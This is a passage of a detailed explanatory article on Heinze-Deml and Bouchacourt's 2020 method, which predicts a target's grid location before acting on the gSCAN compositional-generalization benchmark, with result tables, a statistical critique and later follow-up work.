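# "Think before you act" (2020): Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt's baseline for compositional generalization

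## The gSCAN benchmark and why standard networks failed it

In *Think before you act* (2020), Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt proposed a small change to a neural network that follows written instructions in a grid world. The modified network predicts which cell holds the object the command refers to before it produces any actions. On gSCAN, a benchmark of such instructions, this change sharply raised accuracy on two test sets that combine familiar words and objects in new ways, but accuracy on a third stayed low.

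Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that each appeared in training. For example, a system trained on red circles and blue squares should be able to pick out a red square. Neural networks often fail at this, though people find it easy. The difficulty is part of a wider problem called distribution shift, in which test data differ systematically from training data. Such test data are called out-of-distribution.

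Heinze-Deml had worked on the wider problem with Meinshausen in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017). They penalized an image classifier whenever its predictions varied across pictures of the same person, which discourages it from relying on incidental features such as image quality. When they reversed the link between image quality and eyeglasses at test time, an ordinary network misclassified 65% of faces and the penalized one 28%. Bouchacourt, with Ruis, Andreas and two others, wrote the paper that introduced gSCAN, *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020).

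### From SCAN to gSCAN

gSCAN takes its name from SCAN, an older benchmark that Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). They wrote a small grammar that generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct action sequence. For example, "jump thrice" maps to JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" maps to LTURN JUMP. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

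The networks' accuracy depended heavily on how the commands were divided between training and test. With a random fifth held out, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When training included every combination of "walk", "run" and "look" but "jump" only as a command on its own, the best accuracy on new "jump" combinations was 1.2%. On action sequences longer than any in training, it was 20.8%. The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" reached 90.3%. The left-turn action occurs in many other training sequences, such as the one for "walk left", so the networks had been trained on it in context, whereas the jump action occurred only in the sequence for "jump" alone.

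SCAN has since become much less of an obstacle. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on the full task for a system trained on randomly generated grammars and given the specification of SCAN's grammar. Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new templates.

By 2020 several methods had made progress on parts of SCAN, but Ruis and colleagues doubted that this progress showed a general ability to compose. SCAN has no visual world, so a command always has the same answer. Replacing "walk" with "jump" in the command only replaces one symbol with another in the output, so a method can do well by learning which symbols are interchangeable. In ordinary language, the same bottle may be "the small bottle" or "the large bottle", depending on what stands next to it. Grounded SCAN, or gSCAN, therefore pairs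 every command with a grid world, and the correct actions depend on both.

### One example, and how the benchmark scores it

*Neural Baseline and GECA for Grounded SCAN*, Ruis's code release for the benchmark's networks, includes one full example on a reduced 4 by 4 grid. The command is "walk to a red circle". Counting rows and columns from zero at the top left, the agent stands in row 2, column 3, facing east. The target, the object that the command refers to, is a red circle of size 1 in row 3, column 2, diagonally below the agent to the left. The grid also holds a red square of size 3, a blue square of size 2 and a green square of size 4. The correct output is "turn left, turn left, walk, turn left, walk". The first two turns leave the agent facing west. It then moves one cell, turns south and moves one more.

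The benchmark uses a 6 by 6 grid, and a 12 by 12 grid for its test of length. Objects come in four colours (red, green, blue, yellow), three shapes (circle, square, cylinder) and sizes 1 to 4. The agent can walk, push, pull, stay, turn left and turn right. It pushes an object until the object meets a wall or another object. Objects of size 3 and 4 are heavy and take two pushes per cell instead of one. A command may also include an adverb. "While spinning" means making a full turn on the spot before each move, "cautiously" means looking in both directions before crossing a grid line, "hesitantly" means pausing after each step, and "while zigzagging" means alternating horizontal and vertical steps.

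The network receives each grid cell as a list of 16 numbers that encode colour, shape, size, and the agent's presence and heading, so it does not have to recognize objects in an image. Only one object in the grid may fit the command. If the command contains "small" or "big", the grid must also contain a similar object of another size, so that the word helps identify the target.

The score is exact match, the share of test examples for which the whole action sequence is correct. An agent that makes one wrong turn on the way to the right object scores the same as one that heads for the wrong object.

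### The splits

The gSCAN test sets, called splits, are labelled by letter. Splits A to H share one training set of 367,933 demonstrations, from which the designers removed certain kinds of example. Split I has its own training set. The table lists what the training data omits for each split, along with the number of test examples given in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue.

| Split | What training omits | Test examples |
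|---|---|---|
| A: Random | Nothing systematic | 19,282 |
| B: Yellow squares | Commands that refer to a yellow square by its colour | 18,718 |
| C: Red squares | Red squares as targets | 37,436 |
| D: Novel direction | Targets to the south-west of the agent | 88,642 |
| E: Relativity | Circles of size 2 as "small" | 16,808 |
| F: Class inference | Pushing a square of size 3 | 11,460 |
| G: Adverb from few examples | "Cautiously", except in *k* examples | 112,880 |
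| H: Adverb to verb | "While spinning" together with "pull" | 38,582 |
| I: Length | Action sequences of more than 15 steps | 198,588 |

Splits B, C and E matter most for the 2020 paper. In B, yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples, but the commands never mention their colour, calling them "the square" or "the small square", for example. The test command is "walk to the yellow square". The word "yellow" is also familiar, because training commands use it for other shapes.

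Split C withholds more. Red squares appear in training only as background objects, never as targets, and the network learns to walk to red circles, red cylinders, and squares of other colours. At test it has to walk to a red square.

Split E combines a word and a situation in a new way. During training, a circle of size 2 may be called "the circle", or "the big circle" if a circle of size 1 is also present. At test, the same circle appears with larger ones, and the command is "walk to the small circle". A network that associates "small" with particular sizes will fail, because finding the right circle requires comparing it with the others in the grid.

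### The baseline network

Ruis and colleagues tested a network built from standard parts. One encoder turns the command into vectors, another does the same for the grid, and a decoder produces the actions one at a time.

The command encoder is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that here reads the words in both directions and produces one vector per word. The grid encoder is a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position. Its filters cover a single cell, a 5 by 5 patch or a 7 by 7 patch, so each cell's vector contains information about the cell's contents and the objects around it.

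The decoder is another LSTM, and it starts from the final state of the command encoder. Before each action it uses attention, a computation that gives each word or grid cell a weight and averages their vectors by those weights. It attends to the words first, and the result is a summary *c* of the part of the command that matters at this step. Then it attends to the cells, using that summary. For cell *k* with vector *s*ₖ, and with *h* for the decoder's previous state, the computation is

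eₖ = vᵀ tanh(W[h; c; sₖ]),  αₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σₗ exp(eₗ),  grid summary = Σₖ αₖsₖ

where *v* and *W* are learned parameters and the weights αₖ add up to one. From the previous action, its own state and the two summaries, the decoder then computes a probability for each possible next action.

Across 200,000 updates, training raises the probability of the demonstrated action at every step. The objective has no term for finding the target, so the network learns to find it only if that helps predict turns and steps.

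### Data augmentation with GECA

The second system that Ruis and colleagues tried keeps the network but changes the training data. It uses GECA, a method proposed in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation* (Andreas, 2019), which treats two fragments as interchangeable if they occur in the same surroundings. From "the cat sang", "the wug sang" and "the cat daxed", it generates "the wug daxed". On SCAN's "jump" test, GECA raised a standard network's accuracy from 0% to 87%. For gSCAN, Ruis and colleagues used GECA to change the command and the target object together, so that "walk to a red circle" could become "walk to a red square", with a red square replacing the circle and the actions unchanged.

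### The scores

The figures below are exact match percentages, given as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. GECA cannot produce longer examples, so Ruis and colleagues did not run it on split I.

| Split | Baseline | GECA |
|---|---|---|
| A: Random | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 87.6 ± 1.19 |
| B: Yellow squares | 54.96 ± 39.39 | 34.92 ± 39.30 |
| C: Red squares | 23.51 ± 21.82 | 78.77 ± 6.63 |
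| D: Novel direction | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| E: Relativity | 35.02 ± 2.35 | 33.19 ± 3.69 |
| F: Class inference | 92.52 ± 6.75 | 85.99 ± 0.85 |
| G: Adverb, *k* = 1 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| H: Adverb to verb | 22.70 ± 4.59 | 11.83 ± 0.31 |
| I: Length | 2.10 ± 0.05 | – |

The baseline follows instructions almost perfectly when the test resembles training, but it handles only one of the eight systematic splits, F. On split G, more examples of "cautiously" hardly help, and the score is still only 4.63% with fifty of them. On split I, the score drops abruptly to 19.32% for sequences of 16 actions, one more than the training maximum, and is below 1% from 18 actions on.

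The standard deviations on B and C matter as much as the means. On B, a standard deviation of 39 points over three runs means that the same network, trained on the same data, did far better in some runs than in others. The mean of 55% therefore does not represent a typical run, and a comparison of two methods on this split is reliable only if the difference is very large or there are many more runs.

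GECA helps on C but lowers the score on A by about ten points, since many of the exchanges it makes are wrong in gSCAN, where no two verbs or adverbs are interchangeable. Its success on C is a little odd. The augmented data contain 83,887 examples with a red square as the target, up from none, but by Ruis and colleagues' count none of those commands mentions the colour. Red squares are then like yellow squares in B, frequent targets that no training command names by colour. Yet GECA reached 97.95% on the plain command for "the red square" and did no better than the baseline on B. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the networks overfit to descriptions of yellow squares that omit the colour, but this does not obviously explain why they did not overfit in the same way for red squares.

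### Finding the target and getting there

Exact match doesn't show whether the baseline chose the wrong destination or the wrong route, so Ruis and colleagues looked at where its attention went. They averaged the attention weights on each grid cell over all steps of an episode and checked whether the target's cell had the highest average. It did in 94% of episodes on split A. Among the episodes that ended in error, it did in 0.08% on split B, 47% on C and 4% on E.

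The errors on B and E are fairly easy to interpret, because the network was almost never attending to the right object when it failed. The errors on C are harder to interpret, because in nearly half of them the target received the most attention but the actions were still wrong. In any case, attention weights are indirect evidence of what a network has identified.

The scores for individual commands support the same conclusion, and for C they are the better evidence. Given "the red square", the baseline succeeded in 8.48% of cases, while an agent that picked an object at random and walked to it correctly would succeed in 16.67%. For "the square", with at most two objects to choose from, the baseline scored 52.92% against a chance level of 50%. On E it reached 53% when the command named the circle's colour as well as its size. The grid then holds exactly two circles of that colour, one larger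 than the other, so a network that responded to the colour but not to "small" would be right about half the time.

The network failed differently on Split D, where it attended to the correct cell but did not reach it. The agent typically walked all the way west or all the way south and then failed to make the last turn, so it finished in the target's row or column in 63% of cases and produced the exact sequence in none. An agent facing east needs three left turns to go west and then south, as in the red-circle example above, and the networks never produced such a pattern of turns spread over a sequence.

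Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt started from this difference. In splits B, C and E, once the agent has identified the target cell, the walk there is like those in training. Finding the target more reliably should therefore improve a network's results on these splits without it having to learn anything new about movement.

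## The method: predicting the target's location before acting

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt treat a gSCAN task as two steps, in which the agent first identifies the target and then navigates to it. They hypothesized that a network trained to predict the target's location would do better on splits B, C and E, where only the first step is new. They note that reasoning in explicit successive steps had already brought progress in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about a picture.

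### The hypothesis as a formula

They state the hypothesis in words only, but it is easier to examine in the notation of probability. Let *x* be the command, *X* the grid, *t* a cell and *y* a whole action sequence. Then

P(y | x, X) = Σₜ P(t | x, X) · P(y | t, x, X)

where the sum runs over all cells. The target term, P(t | x, X), is the probability that cell *t* holds the target. The action term, P(y | t, x, X), is the probability of the actions given that it does.

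The equation holds for any task, so the hypothesis is about how well a network's estimate of each term generalizes from training to test. On split C, the estimate of the target term may fail because no training example has a red square as its target. The estimate of the action term should still hold. Given the target's cell, the right actions depend on the agent's position and direction, the verb and adverb, and, for pushing and pulling, the object's weight and whatever blocks its path. Training covers all of these. A network that has learned the action term should therefore be able to use it unchanged on splits B, C and E, and exact match should rise as the target term improves. On split D, the baseline already attended to the right cell but could not produce the route to it, so Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt expected no gain there or on the other splits that change how the agent has to move.

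Written this way, the hypothesis resembles an idea from research on distribution shift, the subject of Heinze-Deml's earlier paper with Meinshausen. The idea is to find a relation that stays the same while other things change, and make the model rely on it. The resemblance is loose because methods in that research usually have to find the stable relation from data, whereas here it follows from the benchmark's design. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt do not claim to apply causal invariance, and they cite the earlier paper only as evidence that networks fail on shifted data.

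The equation also does not guarantee that the action term carries over; this is a prediction that needs testing. The decoder receives the whole grid and the whole command, including the phrase "red square", which never occurs in training. The unfamiliar phrase may cause errors even when the decoder is given the correct cell.

### The earlier auxiliary loss

Ruis's code release for gSCAN already included an optional auxiliary loss, an extra training objective added to the main one, that trains the network to locate the target. The network predicts the target from the decoder's attention. It sums each cell's attention weights over all decoder steps, then applies a softmax to turn the 36 sums into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability at the true cell.

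A small demonstration in Ruis's release includes attention weights for the red-circle walk described earlier, from a network trained for only 1,000 updates with the auxiliary loss off. Over the five output steps, the target's cell received a total weight of 0.68 and the agent's own cell 0.67. A softmax over the totals for all sixteen cells gives the target a probability of about 9%, so the auxiliary loss would have pushed the network to attend to the target more if it had been on.

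Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt report that this loss brought no clear improvement. This may be because the sums are complete only after the last action, so no prediction is available when the decoder chooses the first one. The loss can shape the network during training, but removing the target prediction at test time would not change any of the actions.

The loss also penalizes perfect attention on short walks. The attention weights at each step add up to one, so a cell's sum can't exceed the number of steps. If the decoder runs for two steps on a 6 by 6 grid and puts all its attention on the target both times, the target's probability is only e² / (e² + 35), or about 0.17. And the loss discourages the decoder from attending to any other cell, such as the agent's, which it may need to work out the route.

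### The "world" and "both" predictors

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt moved the prediction so that it happens before decoding. The network encodes the command and the grid as before, classifies the target's cell from those encodings, and then produces actions. They tried two versions of the classifier.

The version called "world" starts from *q*, the last hidden state of the command encoder, which is one vector for the whole command. It compares *q* with each cell's vector *s*ₖ by scaled dot-product attention, the kind that Transformers use:

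aₖ = exp(q·sₖ / √p) / Σₗ exp(q·sₗ / √p)

Here *p* is the length of the vectors. The dot product q·sₖ is large when the command vector and the cell vector point in similar directions, so a cell whose contents fit the command can get a large weight aₖ. (A dot product needs vectors of equal length. In the baseline a command vector has 100 entries and a cell vector 150, so the network must first convert at least one of them, a step that the paper leaves out.) The network then multiplies each cell's vector by its weight and joins the results to *q* in one long vector:

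u = [a₁s₁; a₂s₂; …; a₃₆s₃₆; q]

Attention normally ends by summing the weighted vectors, but Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt kept the vector for each grid cell separate. This follows from the size they give for *u*, d²·3·c_out + h_e, where *d* is the width of the grid, c_out the number of features for each of the three filter sizes, and h_e the size of the command vector. With the settings that Ruis and colleagues used, *u* has 36 × 150 + 100 = 5,500 entries for a 6 by 6 grid. Keeping the cells separate makes sense because the classifier has to predict a position, and summing over the cells would discard most of the information about where each object is.

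The version called "both" replaces *q* with a summary of the command that depends on the grid. The cell vectors first attend to the word vectors, and the weighted sum of the word vectors is the new summary. This summary then attends to the cells, just as *q* does in "world", and the network joins it to the weighted cell vectors. In the paper's notation, with *h*ᶜ for the word vectors and *H*ˢ for the cell vectors, the steps are

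h̃ᶜ = DotAttention(Hˢ, hᶜ),  H̃ˢ = DotAttention(h̃ᶜ, Hˢ),  u = [H̃ˢ; h̃ᶜ]

In "push a small red square cautiously", the verb and the adverb do not affect which object is the target. "World" uses a vector that compresses all the words, whereas "both" can give the irrelevant ones less weight. In principle, "both" can also give more weight to the words that distinguish the objects present. The paper does not explain how the attention from 36 cells becomes a single summary of the command.

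In both versions a linear layer maps *u* to *d*² scores, one per cell. On the 6 by 6 grid that means 5,500 inputs, 36 outputs and 198,000 weights. The layer has separate weights for every position and fits only one grid size. For the 12 by 12 grid of the length test it would need 21,700 inputs and 144 outputs. A log-softmax then turns each score *z*ₖ into the logarithm of a probability:

ℓₖ = zₖ − log Σₗ exp(zₗ)

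The target loss is −ℓₖ at the true cell. Training multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the action loss. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt settled on a weight of 0.3 in "world" and 0.7 in "both".

A dot product plausibly helps with new combinations of colour and shape, though Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt do not make this argument. It adds up separate contributions from the entries of the vectors. If some entries come to represent colour and others shape, then for "the red square" a red circle matches on colour, a blue square matches on shape, and a red square matches on both and scores highest, even if it was never a target before. Size is harder because the grid encodes the four sizes as four unrelated numbers, so the input does not place size 2 between sizes 1 and 3. Also, when a training command asks for a small circle, any circle of size 2 in the grid is a wrong answer.

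### Passing the prediction to the decoder

The target loss trains the encoders to produce vectors from which the classifier can find the target, but it does not ensure that the decoder uses this information. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt therefore also "weigh the world encodings" by the log-softmax scores before the decoder attends to them. Their ablation, which removes only this weighting, suggests that it is a necessary part of the method. The old auxiliary loss could not have supplied these weights because its scores are available only after decoding.

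How the weighting works is less clear. Taken literally, it multiplies each cell's vector by its score:

s′ₖ = ℓₖ · sₖ

Suppose the classifier gives the correct cell a probability of 0.97 and the other 35 cells share the remaining 0.03 equally. The log score is then about −0.03 for the target and −7.06 for every other cell. The grid encoder ends with a function that sets negative values to zero, so no feature is negative before the weighting. A feature value of 2 becomes −0.06 in the target's cell and about −14 in any other cell. The multiplication shrinks the target's features almost to zero, while it enlarges those of the other cells and flips their sign. If the classifier were completely certain, the target's vector would be all zeros.

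This is the opposite of what one would expect from a weighting meant to emphasize the target. A decoder could still learn to use it, because the target's near-zero vector stands out among large negative ones and the attention function can learn to give it a high score. But the decoder also needs the contents of the vectors, and the weighting makes the target's features small relative to those of other cells. If the target gets 99% of the attention and another cell gets 1%, the other cell's features enter the average with a factor of 0.07 and the target's with 0.03. The decoder might instead rely on the surrounding cells, whose vectors also carry information about the target.

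Two other operations would fit the stated purpose better. Multiplying by the probabilities would scale the target's features by 0.97 and any other cell's by less than 0.001. The network could instead leave the features unchanged and add each log score to the decoder's attention score *e*ₖ, which amounts to multiplying exp(*e*ₖ) by the predicted probability. If the decoder's own scores were equal across cells, the target would then get 97% of the attention. Log scores are often used for this reason, but adding them to the attention scores does not match the description, in which the weighting applies to the encodings and comes before the attention.

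The code would show exactly which operation Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt used. They wrote that they would make it available, but a release is hard to find. They built on Ruis's repository, whose documentation lists the older auxiliary task but not "world" or "both". Anyone who reimplements the method therefore has to choose an operation.

### Extra supervision and unchanged parts

Unlike the baseline, the method needs the target's true location for every training example. In gSCAN this requires no extra labeling, because the program that generates each grid also records the target's row and column. At test time the network gets only the command and the grid.

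For a "walk" command, the agent's starting position, heading and demonstrated actions already determine the target's location, because the agent finishes on the target's cell. The label makes this location explicit and gives the network a direct error signal for choosing the wrong object.

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt argue that GECA uses more supervision than their method because it regenerates the grid to match each altered command. The argument is convincing on split C, where GECA supplies the targets that were held out, while a location label adds no new pairing of colour and shape. But GECA, as Ruis and colleagues applied it, also requires the identity of the target object, so both methods need more than commands, grids and actions.

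The rest of the network is unchanged, and no separate planner computes a path to the predicted cell. The decoder still receives a vector for every cell, including the agent's cell and any obstacles, and it can in principle direct the agent somewhere other than the predicted cell. The "thinking" in the title is a single classification, which the network makes from the initial grid and does not revise as the agent moves.

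## What improved, what did not, and how firm the numbers are

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt trained their "world" and "both" models and, for comparison, the original network with the older auxiliary loss from Ruis's code release. They trained each model five times with different random seeds, for 200,000 iterations each time. For the original network without a target loss and the version with GECA, they copied the scores from Ruis and colleagues instead of rerunning the models.

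For each model, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt chose the target loss weight and dropout rates (the share of the network randomly switched off during training) that gave the best exact match on gSCAN's development set. That set is a small subset of split A, which has the same distribution as the training data, so the scores on splits B, C and E did not influence the choice.

The table gives exact match and target accuracy as percentages, with the mean and spread over five runs. Target accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model correctly predicts the grid cell that holds the target. The last two columns are for an ablation that keeps the target predictor but removes the weighting of the grid vectors.

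| Split and measure | Older auxiliary loss | "World" | "Both" | "World", no weighting | "Both", no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: exact match | 92.88 ± 0.78 | 93.94 ± 0.70 | 94.19 ± 0.71 | 89.98 ± 3.04 | 93.15 ± 0.35 |
| A: target accuracy | 95.50 ± 2.51 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 |
| B: exact match | 61.18 ± 30.10 | 87.31 ± 4.38 | 86.45 ± 6.28 | 68.65 ± 11.51 | 54.38 ± 17.14 |
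| B: target accuracy | 68.94 ± 36.60 | 95.36 ± 4.26 | 94.24 ± 5.70 | 89.50 ± 3.58 | 79.53 ± 24.04 |
| C: exact match | 11.73 ± 5.05 | 79.77 ± 11.01 | 81.07 ± 10.12 | 19.23 ± 13.53 | 60.03 ± 12.91 |
| C: target accuracy | 5.02 ± 6.80 | 90.23 ± 10.35 | 89.90 ± 9.70 | 65.30 ± 22.66 | 83.72 ± 21.19 |
| E: exact match | 50.51 ± 14.08 | 52.80 ± 9.96 | 43.43 ± 7.00 | 45.03 ± 10.77 | 38.11 ± 4.11 |
| E: target accuracy | 61.58 ± 19.36 | 71.26 ± 13.41 | 57.57 ± 12.15 | 47.62 ± 8.39 | 60.45 ± 13.04 |

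### Gains on yellow and red squares

The gain is largest on split C, where red squares are targets for the first time. "World" and "both" get about 80% of the action sequences right, while the original network gets 23.51% and the network with the older loss gets 11.73%. On split B, where commands refer to yellow squares by color for the first time, the new versions score about 87%, compared with 54.96% for the original network and 61.18% for the one with the older loss.

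Target accuracy rose along with exact match, as hypothesized. On C it went from 5.02% with the older loss to about 90%. All three models trained with the same location labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the gain. The labels may even do harm on this split, since a loss that penalizes every wrong cell also trains the network to avoid red squares, which are never the right answer in training. With the older loss, the network located red squares less often than random picking would, which succeeds in 8% to 50% of cases, depending on the command. "World" and "both" trained under the same kind of penalty but still located red squares in most cases.

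On C, the new versions improve only on the two baselines, since GECA already had 78.77%. But they matched GECA without training on the red-square targets that GECA adds to the data.

### Locating the target without using the location

On C, "world" without the weighting predicts the right cell in 65.3% of examples but produces the right actions in only 19.23%. So in at least 46% of all examples, it located the red square correctly but produced the wrong actions. Evidently, a network can encode the target's location without its actions depending on it.

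The encoders' vectors may contain what the classifier needs to locate a red square, but training does little to make the decoder use that information. The decoder's own attention over the grid is enough to find the kinds of target that occur in training, but the way it learns to pick a destination fails on red squares.

The drop on C overstates the effect, because target accuracy also fell, from 90.23% to 65.3%. With the weighting, errors in the actions presumably also adjust the predictor during training, which may help it generalize. Split B allows a fairer comparison for "world", where removing the weighting lowers target accuracy by only 6 points but exact match by 19.

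The evidence for "both" is more mixed. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt write that the auxiliary loss alone is not enough to improve performance, yet "both" without the weighting scores 60.03% on C, far above either baseline. Its 54.38% on B is no improvement. The two versions of "world" share all their settings, but the ablated "both" used more dropout in the decoder and grid encoder than the full version, and a target-loss weight of 0.3 instead of 0.7. These differences may explain some of its drop.

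### Success once the target is found

Dividing exact match by target accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often the actions are right once the model has found the target. For "world" the result is 94% on A, 92% on B, 88% on C and 74% on E.

The estimate assumes that the model never produces the right actions after predicting the wrong cell. This assumption fails for the older auxiliary loss on C, where dividing 11.73 by 5.02 gives an impossible 234%. More than half of that model's correct sequences must have come with a wrong prediction. Its predictor only adds up the decoder's attention over all steps, so another cell, such as the agent's own, can get the highest total even when the agent reaches the target.

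In "world" the prediction feeds into the decoder, so such cases should be rarer, but the decoder still receives the whole grid and can sometimes succeed in spite of a wrong prediction. Even without the assumption, the averages set limits. If *M* is exact match and *T* is target accuracy, both as fractions, then

(M + T − 1) / T ≤ success rate once the target is found ≤ M / T

For "world", this gives 87% to 92% on B, 78% to 88% on C, and 34% to 74% on E. On A, where the predictor is always right, it gives exactly 94%.

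The ranges support the idea that the ability to reach a known cell carries over to B, and mostly to C. On C the rate is at least 6 points lower than on A, so the unfamiliar phrase or target still causes some errors after the predictor has found the right cell. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt looked for cases where the model identifies the target but fails at decoding, and reported no sign of them. That is fair for B, where the loss is small, but not for E, where "world" found the target but acted wrongly in at least 18% of all examples, compared with 6% on A.

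The routes on E are no harder. In *A Minimal Model for Compositional Generalization on gSCAN*, Hein and Diepold (2022) gave their own small network the true target location, and it scored 100% on A, B, C and E. A more likely reason is that target accuracy depends only on which cell gets the highest probability. Suppose the predictor gives the right circle a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45. The prediction counts as correct, but the logarithms used for the weighting are −0.60 and −0.80, which barely distinguish the two circles for the decoder.

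### Why "small" remained hard

On split E, "world" scored 52.8% and "both" scored 43.43%. These scores are above the original network's 35.02%, but the older auxiliary loss had already reached 50.51%, so predicting the target before acting brought no clear further gain.

The scores depend strongly on whether the command names a colour. "World" scored 69.62% for "small yellow circle", 64.46% for green, 61.72% for blue and 57.59% for red, but 42.24% for "small circle". With the older loss, the network scored about 66% for every colour and 34.83% without one. "Both" scored between 54% and 63% with a colour and 28.57% without. Each model's overall score lies midway between its scores with and without a colour, so about half of the test commands must leave out the colour.

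When the command names a colour, a guess between the two matching circles is right half the time. Without a colour, there are usually more circles to choose from. Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt conclude that the agent "genuinely fails to understand relativity". The scores with a colour are somewhat better than guessing, especially as an agent that guessed and then moved as reliably as "world" does on A would get only 47%. But this small advantage does not show that the network compares sizes. The "small" circles in its training data have size 1 or 3, never 2. A network that had only learned to pick those sizes would choose wrongly whenever the larger circle had size 3, and might choose correctly when it had size 4. Scores for each size of the larger circle would help to distinguish this from guessing, but Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt break the scores down only by command.

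They attribute the difference from the other splits to what the network has to combine. Splits B and C require new combinations of known parts, such as a known colour with a known shape. In split E, the words "the small circle" stay the same, but they can refer to a circle of size 1, 2 or 3, depending on the other circles in the grid.

### How much five runs can show

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt label their ± figures standard errors, but these are almost certainly standard deviations, like the ones they copied from Ruis and colleagues. A standard deviation measures how much single runs differ from each other, while a standard error measures the uncertainty of their mean and, for five runs, is less than half as large. The figure for the older loss on B is 30.1, but the standard error of five percentages cannot exceed about 24.5, the value for two runs at 0% and three at 100%.

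If the reported spreads are standard deviations, none of the *n* runs behind a mean can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from it. On C, every run of "world" must therefore have scored at least 57% and every run of "both" at least 60%, while no run of the original network can have exceeded 55% and no run with the older loss 22%. This makes the gain over the baselines on C firm. The lead over GECA is not firm, because it is only one or two points, with spreads of 7 to 11.

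On B, the original network's scores had a standard deviation of 39.39 over three runs, so at least one run must have scored 77% or more. The original network could therefore sometimes come close to the new versions. The improvement is mainly in reliability, since none of the ten runs of "world" and "both" can have scored below 73%.

Other research suggests that such variation is common in tests of generalization. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of a language model that differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on data like the training set, but they ranged from 0% to 66% on a test that swapped subject and object. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers from hundreds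 of seeds to add numbers, and tested them on longer numbers than in training. At many model sizes, the runs clustered into two separate groups, successes and failures. At those sizes, the average of a few runs depends largely on how many happen to succeed.

Split B seems to behave like this. Hein and Diepold trained their own network from ten seeds, and about half of the runs scored 90% to 99% on B while the rest scored 35% to 55%. If each run of "world" and "both" had the same even odds of scoring high, ten good runs in a row would happen about one time in a thousand. Those odds come from a different network, so they are only a rough guide, but lucky seeds probably don't explain the result on B.

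The way the settings were chosen makes smaller differences somewhat less certain. It was fair to choose them without using B, C and E, but accuracy on familiar data may be a poor predictor of accuracy on new combinations. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, compared Transformers on COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical forms. Three versions scored 100% on data like the training set, but between 62% and 80% on the generalization test. There is no obvious better procedure, though. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, tried selection criteria designed for compositional tests of image classifiers, and these did no better than ordinary validation. The nine-point lead of "world" over "both" on E, for example, may reflect their settings or seeds as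 much as their design.

### "Trivially solved", and the scores left out

In their abstract, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt write that two tasks "are trivially solved with our approach". The change to the network is small, but "solved" is too strong, because "World" fails on about one in eight examples of B and one in five of C, compared with one in sixteen of A.

Even on A, the new versions score about 94%, below the original network's 97.69%. The spreads there are below one point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The predictor finds every target on A, so all the remaining errors are in the actions. The new predictor is not necessarily the cause, because the network with the older loss scored even lower, at 92.88%. All three models had a target loss, and none used dropout in the decoder, where Ruis and colleagues had used a rate of 0.3. Either difference could have lowered the score. Rerunning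 the original network with the new settings would have helped to separate the two possible causes.

Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt give no scores for the remaining splits. They report only that they saw no improvements, as they had expected, so performance could have dropped on some of these splits. A drop like the one on A would matter on F, where the original network scored 92.52%.

Later papers quote the results differently. *Compositional Networks Enable Systematic Generalization for Grounded Language Understanding* (Kuo, Katz and Barbu, 2020) lists only the scores of the "both" version, including 43.43% on E. *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) lists the better of the two versions' scores for each split. Its row combines 87.31% on B and 52.8% on E from "world" with 81.07% on C from "both", so neither version achieved all the scores in the row.

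## Later tests of separating the target from the action, on gSCAN and in robots

By 2021, other networks could find the targets on splits B, C and E more reliably than "world" and "both", without needing location labels. Later experiments tested the two-step hypothesis more directly by giving a network or a robot the right target and measuring how often it acted correctly.

### Networks without location labels

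Split E, where Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt's method brought no clear gain, requires the network to compare circles. Gao, Huang and Mooney (2020), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding*, built such comparisons into their network. In each of four rounds, every object sends a vector to every other object, with weights that depend on the command, and updates its own vector from what it receives. A circle's vector can therefore encode that a larger circle is present. This network scored 87.32% on E, against 50.26% without the exchange.

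The spread on E was 27.38 points over six runs. Since no run can exceed 100%, at least one must have scored about 32% or less, which is no better than the original baseline. Five runs at 98.5% and one at 31.4% would produce this mean and spread. The network can evidently learn to compare sizes, but does not in every run.

Qiu and colleagues got higher and steadier scores from a general-purpose Transformer. In its encoder, the words attend to the grid cells and the cells attend to the words. Over five runs it averaged 99.90% on B, 99.25% on C and 99.02% on E. When they removed the attention between words and cells, these scores fell to 31%, 32% and 43%, although the score on A was still 97%.

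They attribute the gain to attention in both directions, and write that earlier networks, including the one from 2020, attended only from the command to the grid. That is true of the 2020 network's "world" version but not of its "both" version, in which the cells also attend to the words. However, "both" uses this step only to form a summary of the command, whereas the Transformer also updates each cell's vector.

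The Transformer needs a lot of data for such a small language. Its scores on most splits dropped markedly when Qiu and colleagues trained it on less than about 40% of the 360,000 examples.

### Harder targets in ReaSCAN

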